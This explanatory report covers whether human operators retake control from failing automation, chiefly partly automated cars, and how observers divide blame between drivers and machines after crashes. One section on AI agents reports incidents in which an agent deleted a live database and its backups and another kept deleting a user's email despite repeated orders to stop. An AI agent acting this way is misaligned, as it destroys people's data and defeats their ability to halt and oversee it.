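# Whether human operators retake control of failing automated systems, and how expected blame affects the choice

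## What does it mean to take over from a failing automated system?

Many machines run by themselves most of the time while a person watches and can take control if something goes wrong. Airliners, power stations and chemical plants have worked this way for decades, and ordinary cars now do too. The person watching has to judge whether and when to step in.

Suppose a driver is on a motorway with two assistance features switched on, one that keeps the car in the middle of its lane and one that keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front. Roadworks have moved the lanes to one side, but the old painted lines still show. The car follows the old lines and begins to drift towards a concrete barrier without sounding a warning. The driver has perhaps three seconds to notice the drift, realise that the car will not correct it, and steer. She may well be unsure whether to intervene, because the car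 has handled odd stretches of road before and she could hit someone in the next lane if she pulls hard on the wheel.

An operator is a person who supervises an automated system and can take control of it, such as a pilot, someone who watches a delivery robot from a remote desk, or a clerk who can overrule a computer's decision. In a takeover, the operator takes back control from the system.

### Supervisory control

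Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it strictly as one or more people setting the starting conditions for a computer, adjusting it from time to time and receiving information from it, while the computer closes the control loop, the cycle of sensing what is happening and acting on it. The name comes from an analogy with a manager who gives general directions to staff, who work out the details and send back summaries.

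Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. For the driver on the motorway, planning means deciding that this road suits the features, and instructing means setting the speed and following distance. Monitoring takes up nearly all the journey. For Sheridan and Hennessy, intervening means interrupting the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or to take emergency action. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button to reopen the doors.

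In *Automation*, a short statement on the field, Sheridan lists six functions, with diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. This extra step matters in the car because the driver has to see that the car is moving sideways and conclude that the movement is an error before she steers. Reaching that conclusion may take her longer than turning the wheel.

Sheridan and Hennessy point out that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which can differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts it too little spends effort on needless checks or does the job by hand, while one who trusts it too much may mistake a real drift for a harmless fluctuation.

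### Who has to watch the road

Some takeovers begin with a takeover request, a signal from the system that the operator must resume control. In others, as *Considering human/machine interactions* by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf notes, the driver takes over without any prompt. When there is a request, the operator's problem is mostly time, because she has to put down whatever she was doing, look up and act before the danger arrives. Without one, she also has to detect the failure herself. A system can signal only limits that its own sensors and software can detect. The car at the roadworks had classed the old lines as the right ones, so its data gave no sign of a problem.

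The kind of takeover a driver should be ready for depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the usual scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It runs from level 0 (no driving automation) to level 5 (full automation under all conditions). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for takeovers.

At level 2, the car both steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, tells drivers that they are still driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they aren't steering. The car at the roadworks is at level 2.

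At level 3, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must take over on request. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, summarizes this in *Levels of Automation* by saying that the system drives and the driver stays available. According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), a level 3 handover should give an inattentive driver some time to get ready. Some level 3 features can bring the car to safety without help in easy circumstances. SAE International's 2018 edition of the standard gives the example of a feature that can pull over onto a clear shoulder but may need the driver where there isn't one.

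At level 4, nobody has to watch the system or be ready to take over. The system handles its own failures within the area or conditions it was built for, as a local driverless taxi must. If the car has a steering wheel, a person may still choose to drive once it leaves that area.

Two details of the scale matter when people argue about fault. The levels belong to features, so a car can be at level 2 on one stretch of road and level 3 on the next, and a driver can lose track. Bloomfield and colleagues mention truck drivers who used level 2 features as though they were level 3, and whose attention lapsed. The levels also describe the driver's role as designed, whatever the driver does in practice. In SAE International's example, someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The stated aim of the 2018 edition is descriptive rather than normative.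 A level 2 label therefore means that the driver is supposed to be watching. It doesn't settle whether people can watch for that long, or who should pay if they fail.

### Why watching is hard

Researchers describe an operator who has lost track of what the system is doing as "out of the loop". The phrase goes back at least to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, and people have used it loosely since. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) proposed definitions based on whether the driver physically controls the car and whether they monitor the situation. Monitoring requires the driver to understand what is happening and how it will develop, as well as watch the road. A driver who both controls and monitors is in the loop. One who only monitors is on the loop, which is where level 2 automation is meant to keep drivers. One who is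 not monitoring is out of the loop, even if they are steering by hand while daydreaming. Merat and colleagues treat these states as points along a continuum.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how operators drift out of the loop, is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge begins with a designer who regards people as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left to do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, to monitor the automated ones, and to take over when the automation fails. She argues that automation makes people worse at these jobs.

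Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. A practised operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots, waits to see the effect, corrects, and overshoots again. Operators in this position cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling. They also take over when they need more skill than routine work requires, because a takeover usually means that something unusual has happened.

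The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once after hours of automatic running has very little information to act on.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge draws on studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Managers can require operators to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can even hide a fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control.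 The owner installed the computer because it does the job better than a person, so Bainbridge calls asking a person to check that it is working properly "an impossible task".

Not all of this carries over to cars. Most drivers still drive by hand for part of the week, so their steering skills probably fade less than a plant operator's skills, and traffic gives them more to watch than a steady dial does. Merat and colleagues warned in 2018 that people often claimed, without concrete evidence, that automation weakens drivers' ability to respond in time. But drivers have less time to respond than some plant operators, whose plants can run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning required a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one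 and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Level 2 driving leaves some failures of this kind to the driver.

Taking over remains difficult as automation improves, and may become harder. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of research on automation, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators of more reliable systems are less aware of the situation and less likely to take over successfully when needed. Bloomfield and colleagues give another reason, based on safety drivers, who sit in test vehicles to catch errors. Engineers fix the errors that safety drivers catch easily, so over time the remaining errors tend to be the ones the drivers are least able to spot.

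### Four ways it can turn out

The operator may or may not take over, and harm may or may not follow. Most of these four outcomes can come about in more than one way, depending on whether the system was in error.

| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator takes over** | Bad intervention, if the system was acting correctly; failed rescue, if it was not | Successful rescue, or a takeover that nobody needed |
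| **Operator does not take over** | Missed intervention, if the system erred; otherwise an accident with some other cause | The system worked, or it erred and luck prevented the harm |

In a missed intervention, the system errs, the operator does not take over, and harm follows. For example, the driver at the roadworks keeps her hands in her lap and the car hits the barrier. The term does not imply that she was at fault, since it applies even if the drift left her only half a second, too little time for any driver to act.

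In a bad intervention, the operator takes over from a system that was acting correctly, and the takeover causes harm. Suppose that on another day the same car follows the new, temporary lines, which bend towards the barrier and then straighten. The driver mistakes the bend for a drift, pulls the wheel and hits a motorcyclist in the next lane.

The two days can look the same to the driver until it is too late to change the decision. Investigators look back already knowing the outcome, and they have much better evidence about some outcomes than others. If the driver steers away from the barrier in time, there is no crash to examine, and nobody can be certain that there would have been one.

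### Five meanings of "responsible"

If the crash in the earlier example of a missed intervention injures a passenger, people will ask whether the driver was responsible. They may mean quite different things by "responsible".

People who ask who was responsible for a crash may be asking about causal responsibility, which is how much a person's or machine's behaviour contributed to the outcome, whether or not anyone was at fault. If a car's software steered towards a barrier where a road crew had left old lines showing, both the software and the crew contributed to the crash. The driver's inaction also contributed if steering would have prevented the crash.

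An operator is morally responsible for a harm if it can fairly count for or against her as a person. Philosophers usually require that she knew, or should have known, what was happening and had enough control to change it. A driver who read messages while the car drifted slowly for ten seconds probably meets both conditions, but one who was watching the road and had only half a second to react does not.

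Blame is the judgement that someone is at fault for a harm and deserves criticism or punishment. Observers make that judgement and can get it wrong. For example, people who read about the crash may blame the driver severely without knowing how little time she had.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for a harm or be punished for it. A court might place it on the driver, the manufacturer or the roadworks contractor, or divide it among them. Someone can be liable without being blamed, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake and nobody thinks worse of the employer.

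Accountability is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's decision to others. Unlike the rest, it can exist before anything has gone wrong. If the driver knows that after a crash the police or her insurer will check the car's data and ask why she did not steer, she is already accountable while she watches the barrier approach.

### Two questions

This report examines what operators do when automation fails and how far expected blame explains their choices. Expected blame means the blame and penalties that an operator, before choosing, thinks each choice could bring. For example, a driver whose car is steering itself might think that people will blame the manufacturer if she leaves the car alone and it crashes, but will blame her if it crashes after she takes the wheel. She might just as easily expect the opposite.

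A driver might also leave the car in charge without weighing anything, because she has not noticed it drifting. To an observer, she looks exactly like a driver who has noticed the drift and thinks it safer for herself not to take over. Expected blame explains what she does only if she foresees that observers would blame her more for one choice than for the other, has time to weigh that difference, and chooses differently because of it.

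## When automation fails, do people take over?

Most drivers take over when they can see something is wrong, but a sizeable minority do not. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 drivers approached an obstacle that their partly automated car would not avoid, and 21 hit it.

There are several reasons a driver might not take over when her car's automation fails. She may not have noticed the failure, or she may have noticed it and expected the system to cope. She may have realised too late that it would not cope. Or she may have been able to act and chosen not to. Expected blame is a plausible explanation mainly in the last case, and even there it is only one possible motive.

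### Not noticing

The effect of taking a driver's attention off the road can be short-lived. Louw (2016) had 75 people supervise a level 2 car in a simulator. Some only watched, while others had light fog across the screen, heavy fog, heavy fog with a visual task, or a clear view with a memory task. When the experimenters asked the drivers to attend to a developing event, the groups at first looked in different places, but these differences disappeared within a second and the groups did not differ in crashes. With about fifteen drivers in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference in crashes. The request to look also helped every driver notice the event, so the study does not show how drivers would respond without a prompt.

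A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared the two kinds of driving by day and at night. When hazards turned into real conflicts, drivers of the automated car made their first manoeuvre later and had less time left before a collision. The researchers also found an isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at one pedestrian, but warned that it might be due to chance. If so, drivers probably saw the hazards about equally soon in both kinds of driving, and those in the automated car lost time between seeing and acting.

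DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to recognise predictable failures, then compared their responses to predictable and unpredictable failures, the latter including mechanical faults and algorithm errors. The drivers changed where they looked as a predictable failure approached, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable failures. Because all 16 drivers were trained, the study doesn't show how much the training itself contributed. It also doesn't show whether drivers responded later to unpredictable failures because they noticed them late or because they noticed them but doubted that anything was wrong.

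### Watching and expecting the car to cope

The drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiments were looking at the obstacle. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the videos of the same 76 people and described the set-up. On a test track near Gothenburg, each driver supervised a Volvo for half an hour while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automation, which researchers call a "Wizard of Oz" set-up. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the Volvo's path.

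The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the Volvo would reach it, and the car in front hid it about 3 seconds later. When it reappeared, the driver had roughly 3 seconds left. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

Before the drive, the experimenters had told the drivers to supervise continuously and step in whenever necessary, and had mentioned that the car could not handle objects in the lane. Most drivers had learned this in a classroom session. Those who looked away too much during the drive received reminders, which kept their eyes on the road. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but this made little difference to the number of crashes.

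In a follow-up analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite what the experimenters had told them. About 77% said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late. All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to deal with the obstacle.

The drivers gave these answers after the event, so they should be read with some caution. A person who has just hit an inflatable car may well infer that she must have trusted the automation, and "I thought the car would brake" is a fairly comfortable thing to tell an experimenter. But the videos support the drivers' account. Pipkorn and colleagues went through them frame by frame and noted when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, including the surprise,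 and some never touched the wheel. Someone who had understood the danger and decided to leave it to the car would presumably have looked surprised as early as the drivers who avoided a crash.

It is harder to tell whether drivers failed to notice the obstacle or expected the car to handle it. About 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the obstacle when they hit it, but some may have missed its first appearance, when they would have had 11 seconds to think about it.

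A professional can make a similar misjudgement. On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car in Mountain View, California, moved at two miles an hour into the path of a city bus travelling at nearly fifteen. According to *Products Liability and Autonomous Vehicles* (Webb, 2016), the test driver did not override the car because he believed the bus would slow down and let it in. Three seconds later they collided, though nobody was hurt. The driver had seen the bus and had a little time to act, but he could not correct the software's mistaken prediction because he had made the same one.

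Bloomfield and colleagues point out that safety drivers learn from experience with a reliable system how rarely they need to intervene, so signs of a hazard may well seem to be false alarms. Trust in the system does not fully explain people's errors, though. The same paper also cites a health care case study in which people using computer aids remained prone to errors caused by the automation even if they stayed vigilant, followed instructions and said they did not trust the technology.

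### Too little time

Much of the research on takeovers measures how long they take. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all done in simulators. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the start of the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

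To separate the influences on these times, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model. Leaving out its error terms, it has the form

ln(T) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where T is the average takeover time, a is a constant, and each x is 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it does not. Because the model works with the logarithm of the time, each condition multiplies the time by a fixed factor. For holding a device such as a phone, b is 0.231, and e^0.231 is about 1.26, so drivers with something in their hands take about 26% longer. The baseline case in the table is a car at level 3 or above that makes an audible request in an urgent situation. The driver is busy with a visual task but has nothing in her hands, and she does not have to allow for other traffic.

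| Situation | Predicted average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Driver must allow for other road users | 2.58 seconds |
| Little urgency | 3.43 seconds |
| Level 2 instead of level 3 or above | 1.62 seconds |

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later review of 51 studies, also found that requests speed drivers up, by about 65%. That is far more than the 0.58 seconds Zhang and colleagues found when they compared conditions within studies. The reviews also differ on traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over more slowly with traffic than without it, whereas the later review found that they took over faster as traffic grew heavier. These are slightly different comparisons, which may explain part of the disagreement.

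Drivers whose cars fail without warning probably take longer to respond than the average of two or three seconds. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request, so most of the drivers had a signal to act. Many had also practised. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people took part in more than one condition. On the road, a dangerous failure may well be the driver's first. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that some people took much longer than average, and that collisions are among these outliers. The figures also don't measure how well people drove after taking over.

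Drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment had about 3 seconds after the obstacle reappeared, and Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations. An alert driver could therefore avoid the obstacle, as most did, but one who spent the first second waiting for the car to brake probably had too little time left. Drivers who say they realised too late may have run out of time because they expected the car to brake.

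Takeover times depend on how motivated drivers are to respond quickly as well as how quickly they can respond, a distinction Zhang and colleagues borrow from research on braking. Drivers take longer when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review in which the average takeover took 1.14 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds available, and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. In an experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took almost 20 seconds. They may use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age, and they suggest that older drivers may make up for their slower reflexes by being more cautious.

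Motivation in this sense is mostly about whether the driver needs to hurry. Takeover time is measured up to the moment the driver intervenes, so a driver who never intervenes has no takeover time. This research can therefore indicate whether a driver had enough time to act, but not why she didn't act.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as changing computer code or managing an inbox. They can act in far less time than a car takes to reach an obstacle. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified what had gone wrong between people and agents in 695 reported incidents from two public databases, allowing more than one classification per incident. In 242 of the incidents, the agent had high autonomy, meaning it took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or observed. In the rest, the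 user was involved in each of the agent's contributions.

In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the failure before it affected later actions or other people. For example, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a security check backwards, so it let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications were released with the flaw.

In another 60 classifications, the failure was visible, but people had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. Fifty-four of these involved high autonomy, or 22% of all high-autonomy incidents. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

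Wang and colleagues also recorded 42 cases in which someone tried to stop the agent or hand the task to a person but failed to restore human control. In 17 of these, the agent had high autonomy. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment watched an agent begin to delete her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It deleted more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and shut the program down. Someone who saw only the damage might think she had not bothered to intervene.

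These numbers describe the published record, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from their relative size. If a user stops an agent before it does any harm, there is no incident to count. The classification also has no category for users who saw the failure and could have stopped it but decided not to. Wang and colleagues relied on what was observable in the source reports and didn't guess at intentions, so the lack of this category isn't evidence that such users are rare.

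Some agents ask for permission before they act, which gives the user a chance to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention to them. It is a position paper that relies partly on users' own accounts, so it can't establish how common this "approval fatigue" is. But it is a reason to be careful with any count of approvals, because the log looks the same whether a user checked the step or approved it without reading.

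### Able to act, and not acting

A clearer example of people not taking over when they had time comes from an experiment with no risk of a crash. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) describes an animated character that keeps a person talking by giving short, sympathetic replies. A remote operator followed the conversation by video and could click a microphone icon to speak through the character. In pilot experiments, the researchers told operators to take over whenever they felt the speaker had lost interest or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even when the conversation had plainly failed and there were long silences.

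Kawai and colleagues offered three explanations. The situation was new, and the operators may not have had time to get used to the system. Social norms may have kept them from interrupting a conversation. And some may have been unable to judge when to step in. The researchers did not test these explanations, none of which is blame. The first and third concern what the operators were able to do. The reluctance to interrupt is a motive, and it somewhat resembles expected blame, since a person afraid of seeming rude is afraid of criticism. But people also avoid interrupting out of habit, without thinking about criticism.

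The researchers then added a message that told the operator when to take over and why. In 20 conversations of eight minutes each, the median was 4.5 takeovers per conversation, and only four conversations had none. The whole change can't be credited to the message, because one operator handled all 20 conversations, knew the purpose of the experiment and had been told to speak when prompted. The result also doesn't distinguish between the three explanations, because a prompt both shows the operator where the problem is and gives her permission to interrupt.

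On real roads, it is even harder to tell whether people chose to take over, because a count of takeovers would include some that no driver decided on. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, which is based on interviews with Tesla drivers, one driver said it was "very hard to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot" while showing the car that their hands were on the wheel. Another said the car "will get mad at you" and switch the feature off after the driver ignores reminders.

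### How much is left for motive to explain

The test-track results give a rough upper limit on how many crashes motive could explain when automation fails suddenly. If 77% of the 21 drivers who crashed did not realise in time that they needed to act, that leaves about five, or 6% to 7% of all 76 drivers. Nearly all of those five must also have expected the car to act, because 95% of the drivers who crashed said they did. Motive may therefore explain one or two of the crashes, or none.

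That estimate depends on the drivers' own accounts, and it comes from an experiment on a closed track, where they risked hitting only a bag or an inflatable car. A driver who might injure someone by swerving has more reason to think about the consequences for herself, though with 3 seconds to act she has little time to do so.

When a system fails slowly, operators' motives have more opportunity to affect whether they take over. An operator watching a conversation break down, or an agent work through a long task, may have minutes to decide. In the listening pilots, nearly half of the operators did not take over. Unfamiliarity and poor judgement could account for many of these cases, but no one has measured how many each explains.

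Motive could also play a part in cases that researchers would attribute to something else. A driver who is unsure whether the car will cope might leave it in control because she expects less blame that way, and afterwards say truthfully that she thought it would brake. Her motives may also affect how closely she decides to watch, long before the failure. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who died when his car drove under a lorry. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had left the driving to the car for most of the journey, whatever he noticed in the last few seconds. None of these studies varied the blame an operator could expect, so they cannot establish how much of the remaining inaction is due to it.

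## Is the human or the machine blamed, and for which mistake?

An operator who worries about blame has to guess how other people would judge a crash. Psychologists study those judgements by giving people short written accounts of accidents, called vignettes, and asking how much each party was to blame. These studies measure how observers assign blame, but not what operators expect or whether that expectation changes what they do.

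When only one driver makes a mistake, people mostly blame that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both make mistakes, people tend to blame the human more, though the difference ranges from large to barely detectable. Some experiments have found that people judge the machine more harshly, mostly after crashes in which only one driver was at fault.

### Hank and the robocar

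Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, wrote stories about cars with two drivers. The main driver drives, and the backup monitors and can override the main driver. Either can be a human or a machine. In the version closest to today's driver assistance, a "robocar" is the main driver and a man called Hank is the backup.

In the missed intervention, the robocar rounds a bend on a mountain road and senses a man walking ahead in its lane. It applies the brakes, but they fail. The other lane is empty, but the car doesn't change lanes. Hank could override it and change lanes himself. He decides not to, and the car kills the man.

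In the bad intervention, the man is walking in the other lane and the car's own lane is clear. The car correctly stays in its lane, but Hank overrides it, and the car changes lanes and kills the man.

Other people read the same stories with the roles reversed, so that Hank drove and the software could override him, or with two humans or two programs in charge. Each of the 786 American respondents read about one of these four arrangements and saw both mistakes. They rated how blameworthy each driver was, and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. Answers to the two questions were similar, so Awad and colleagues pooled them, and their figures for blame include causal responsibility. A second experiment, with 779 people, compared the pairs of one human and one program with an ordinary car and a driverless one.

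After a bad intervention, people blamed whoever had intervened. In the first experiment, they rated Hank's blame at 87 when he wrongly overrode the software, and the software's at 84 when it wrongly overrode him. They rated the blame of the main driver, who had done nothing wrong, at 16 if it was the software and 19 if it was Hank.

When a robocar made a mistake and its human backup failed to intervene, people blamed the robocar less than the human, rating them 57 and 73. A robocar that behaved the same way but had a second program as its backup was rated 68, so having a human backup reduced the blame on the machine by about 11 points. Human backups were blamed almost equally whether they failed to correct a machine (73) or another human driver (74).

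In the second experiment, people blamed Hank, the driver, only slightly less for missing the automated car's mistake (a rating of 70) than for making the same mistake alone in an ordinary car (76).

### How much worse is a bad intervention?

The table gives the average ratings for the robocar with Hank as its backup. The operator's share is his rating divided by the sum of the two ratings.

| | Blame on the operator | Blame on the machine | Operator's share of the total |
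|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Bad intervention | 86.9 | 16.2 | 84% |
| Missed intervention | 72.7 | 57.2 | 56% |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Bad intervention | 83.1 | 22.1 | 79% |
| Missed intervention | 70.2 | 59.5 | 54% |

The operator's blame rating is 13 or 14 points higher for a bad intervention than for a missed one, an increase of nearly a fifth, while the operator's share of the blame is about 50% larger. The two measures differ because the operator's rating changes little between the two mistakes, but the machine's is roughly three times as high for a missed intervention.

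Whether an operator should worry more about his blame rating or his share of the blame depends on the form the blame takes. If he fears losing his licence or his friends' respect, the rating is the better guide, because it helps him little if people also blame the car. If he would have to pay part of a fixed sum, the share is closer to what he would lose. Respondents rated each driver on a separate scale, and could have given both 100, rather than dividing blame between them.

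The brakes complicate the comparison because they fail only in the missed intervention. Some people in the second experiment read about Hank driving an ordinary car alone. They rated the car or its maker at 18 when he swerved into the man, and at 36 when the brakes failed and he did not swerve. No software made a decision in either story, so the brakes probably account for most of the increase. If they raised the robocar's rating by the same amount, the operator's share for a missed intervention would be about 63% without them, instead of 54%. This rough correction suggests that the table overstates the difference between the two mistakes.

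The stories also make Hank's state of mind unusually simple. In the missed intervention, he "decided to not override", whereas most of the drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment said they had not realised in time that they needed to act. Readers might be more lenient if they knew the same was true of Hank. In the bad intervention, the story gives no reason for what he does. A real driver would probably have mistaken a safe manoeuvre for a dangerous one, but some readers may have thought Hank was reckless, or even murderous. Both of his ratings may be too high for the ordinary versions of these mistakes, and the experiments can't show which is more inflated.

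### How large is the gap?

When the team published the work in a journal in 2020, it reported five experiments. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release, puts the number of respondents at almost 5,000. In all five, people blamed the human more than the machine after a missed intervention, but the size of the gap varied:

| Experiment | Extra blame on the human, in points out of 100 |
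|---|---|
| First: stories about Hank | 16.9 |
| Second: stories about Hank | 17.5 |
| Third: dilemmas in which someone dies either way | 3.6 |
| Fourth: mock news reports, online volunteers | 10.7 |
| Fifth: mock news reports, sample matched to the US population | 2.6 |

In the third experiment, the drivers had to choose between killing five pedestrians and killing one. Staying in lane is less clearly a mistake when the alternative is to run over someone who had been safe, which may explain why people gave less weight to who was driving.

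The fall from 10.7 to 2.6 matters more. The fourth and fifth experiments used the same set-up, so the difference probably comes from who took part. The first four recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and their typical respondent was in their early thirties. The fifth used a matched sample of 2,000 people with a median age of 49. The direction of the result held in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, so it isn't due to chance. But a driver who knew only the fifth experiment could reasonably expect the public to blame her and the car about equally.

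Awad and colleagues expect jurors to be too lenient on manufacturers when both drivers err, and they suggest that federal rules may be needed to compensate. A gap of 2.6 points is a much weaker reason to worry about this than a gap of 17 points would be, especially as nobody in these experiments heard evidence or discussed a verdict.

They see the same pattern in the reaction to the 2016 death of a Tesla driver whose car went under a lorry. Neither he nor the car had braked, but the press focused on him. A rumour spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. The case fits the pattern, but the rumour could have turned people against the driver even if they did not generally blame machines less.

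### When people blame the machine more

Liu and Du (2021) found almost the opposite for cars that a driver has to supervise. People were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*.

In each story, though, either the driver or the automation was solely at fault. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, point out that Liu and Du described the automation's failure as a malfunction and the driver's as inattentiveness. Most drivers have let their attention wander without consequence, whereas a malfunction suggests a defective product, so the wording alone might explain the result.

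Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) avoided this problem in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* by giving the human and the machine the same mistakes. Each story had one driver, who caused a crash. In the first study, 198 people read six stories each, and in the second, 317 people read five each. Some situations were simple and some were complex. The second study also included novel situations, which drivers rarely meet and have to work out how to handle.

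Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed the machine more than the human in both complex and novel situations. Only the simple situations in the second study gave no clear difference. The results did not show people taking account of what each kind of driver is good at. If they had, they might have been harder on the computer, which reacts quickly, when a drunk pedestrian jumped into the road. They might also have forgiven it more easily when the only way past a stationary vehicle was to cross the central line illegally, because people are better at improvising.

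People blamed both human and machine drivers much less when the situation was harder. In the second study, average blame per story was 73 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between human and machine was small by comparison.

People may blame machines more because they think machines drive better and should have avoided the crash. Franklin and colleagues reject this explanation because their respondents thought the machine more likely to make a mistake. But the respondents were asked this after reading five stories about crashes, which could have damaged the machine's reputation more than the human's. Awad and colleagues cite research in which people lost trust in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same error. Franklin and colleagues leave open the possibility that people hold machines to a higher standard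 regardless of how skilled they think machines are. People who trusted automated vehicles more did blame them more, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues did find that people took account of each driver's abilities. They showed 206 British adults six road incidents, telling half that the driver was an experienced human and half that it was an advanced computer system with an impeccable safety record. People blamed the computer more in five of the incidents, but blamed the human much more in the sixth, which involved a bus. In a follow-up experiment, they traced the reversal to how easily a human could have seen the accident coming. Franklin and colleagues may have missed this effect because they sorted situations by difficulty, which can have many different causes.

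### One mistake or two

The number of mistakes explains part of the disagreement. Liu and Du, and Franklin and colleagues, described crashes with one driver at fault. When two drivers are at fault, people can divide the blame unevenly, and the respondents who read about Hank and the robocar put less of it on the machine.

This doesn't explain everything, because the second Hank experiment also included cars with only one driver. For failing to swerve, people rated the human and the machine almost identically, at 75.7 and 75.6. For swerving into the man, they gave the human 85 and the machine 81. So the human's disadvantage disappeared when there was only one driver, but people didn't blame the machine more than the human. The extra blame for the machine that Franklin and colleagues found must come from something else, such as the wider range of situations in their stories. It is also small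 enough that another experiment could miss it by chance.

*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Even with two agents involved, people blamed whichever one had violated a norm, and blamed humans and machines to the same extent. In the third study, the more people blamed either agent, the less they blamed the other. In the stories about Hank, by contrast, a human partner reduced the blame on the machine, but a machine partner did not reduce the blame on Hank.

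The obvious difference is that Hank was supervising the robocar and was supposed to correct its mistakes, whereas the humans and machines in Meier and colleagues' stories acted independently of each other. People may feel that if they blame Hank for not correcting the car's mistake, they don't need to blame the car as well.

People also blamed Hank more than the software when he was driving and it was the backup, so the backup doesn't always get most of the blame. They rated Hank at 78 and the software at 53, a wider gap than when he was supervising. Perhaps people see the driver as the cause of the trouble and the software as a safety feature that didn't work. Or they may consider a human at the controls responsible for the car, whoever is supervising. There is little direct evidence for either idea. Awad and colleagues did test whether people blamed the machine less because they thought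 it less competent, but people rated humans and machines as equally competent.

### Who counts as the machine

Blaming "the machine" can mean blaming the software, the car or the company that made it. In their second experiment, Awad and colleagues asked some people about the car and others about the company, so each respondent could blame only one party besides Hank. They merged the two sets of ratings because they were similar. Liu and Du's finding covers both the automation and its manufacturer.

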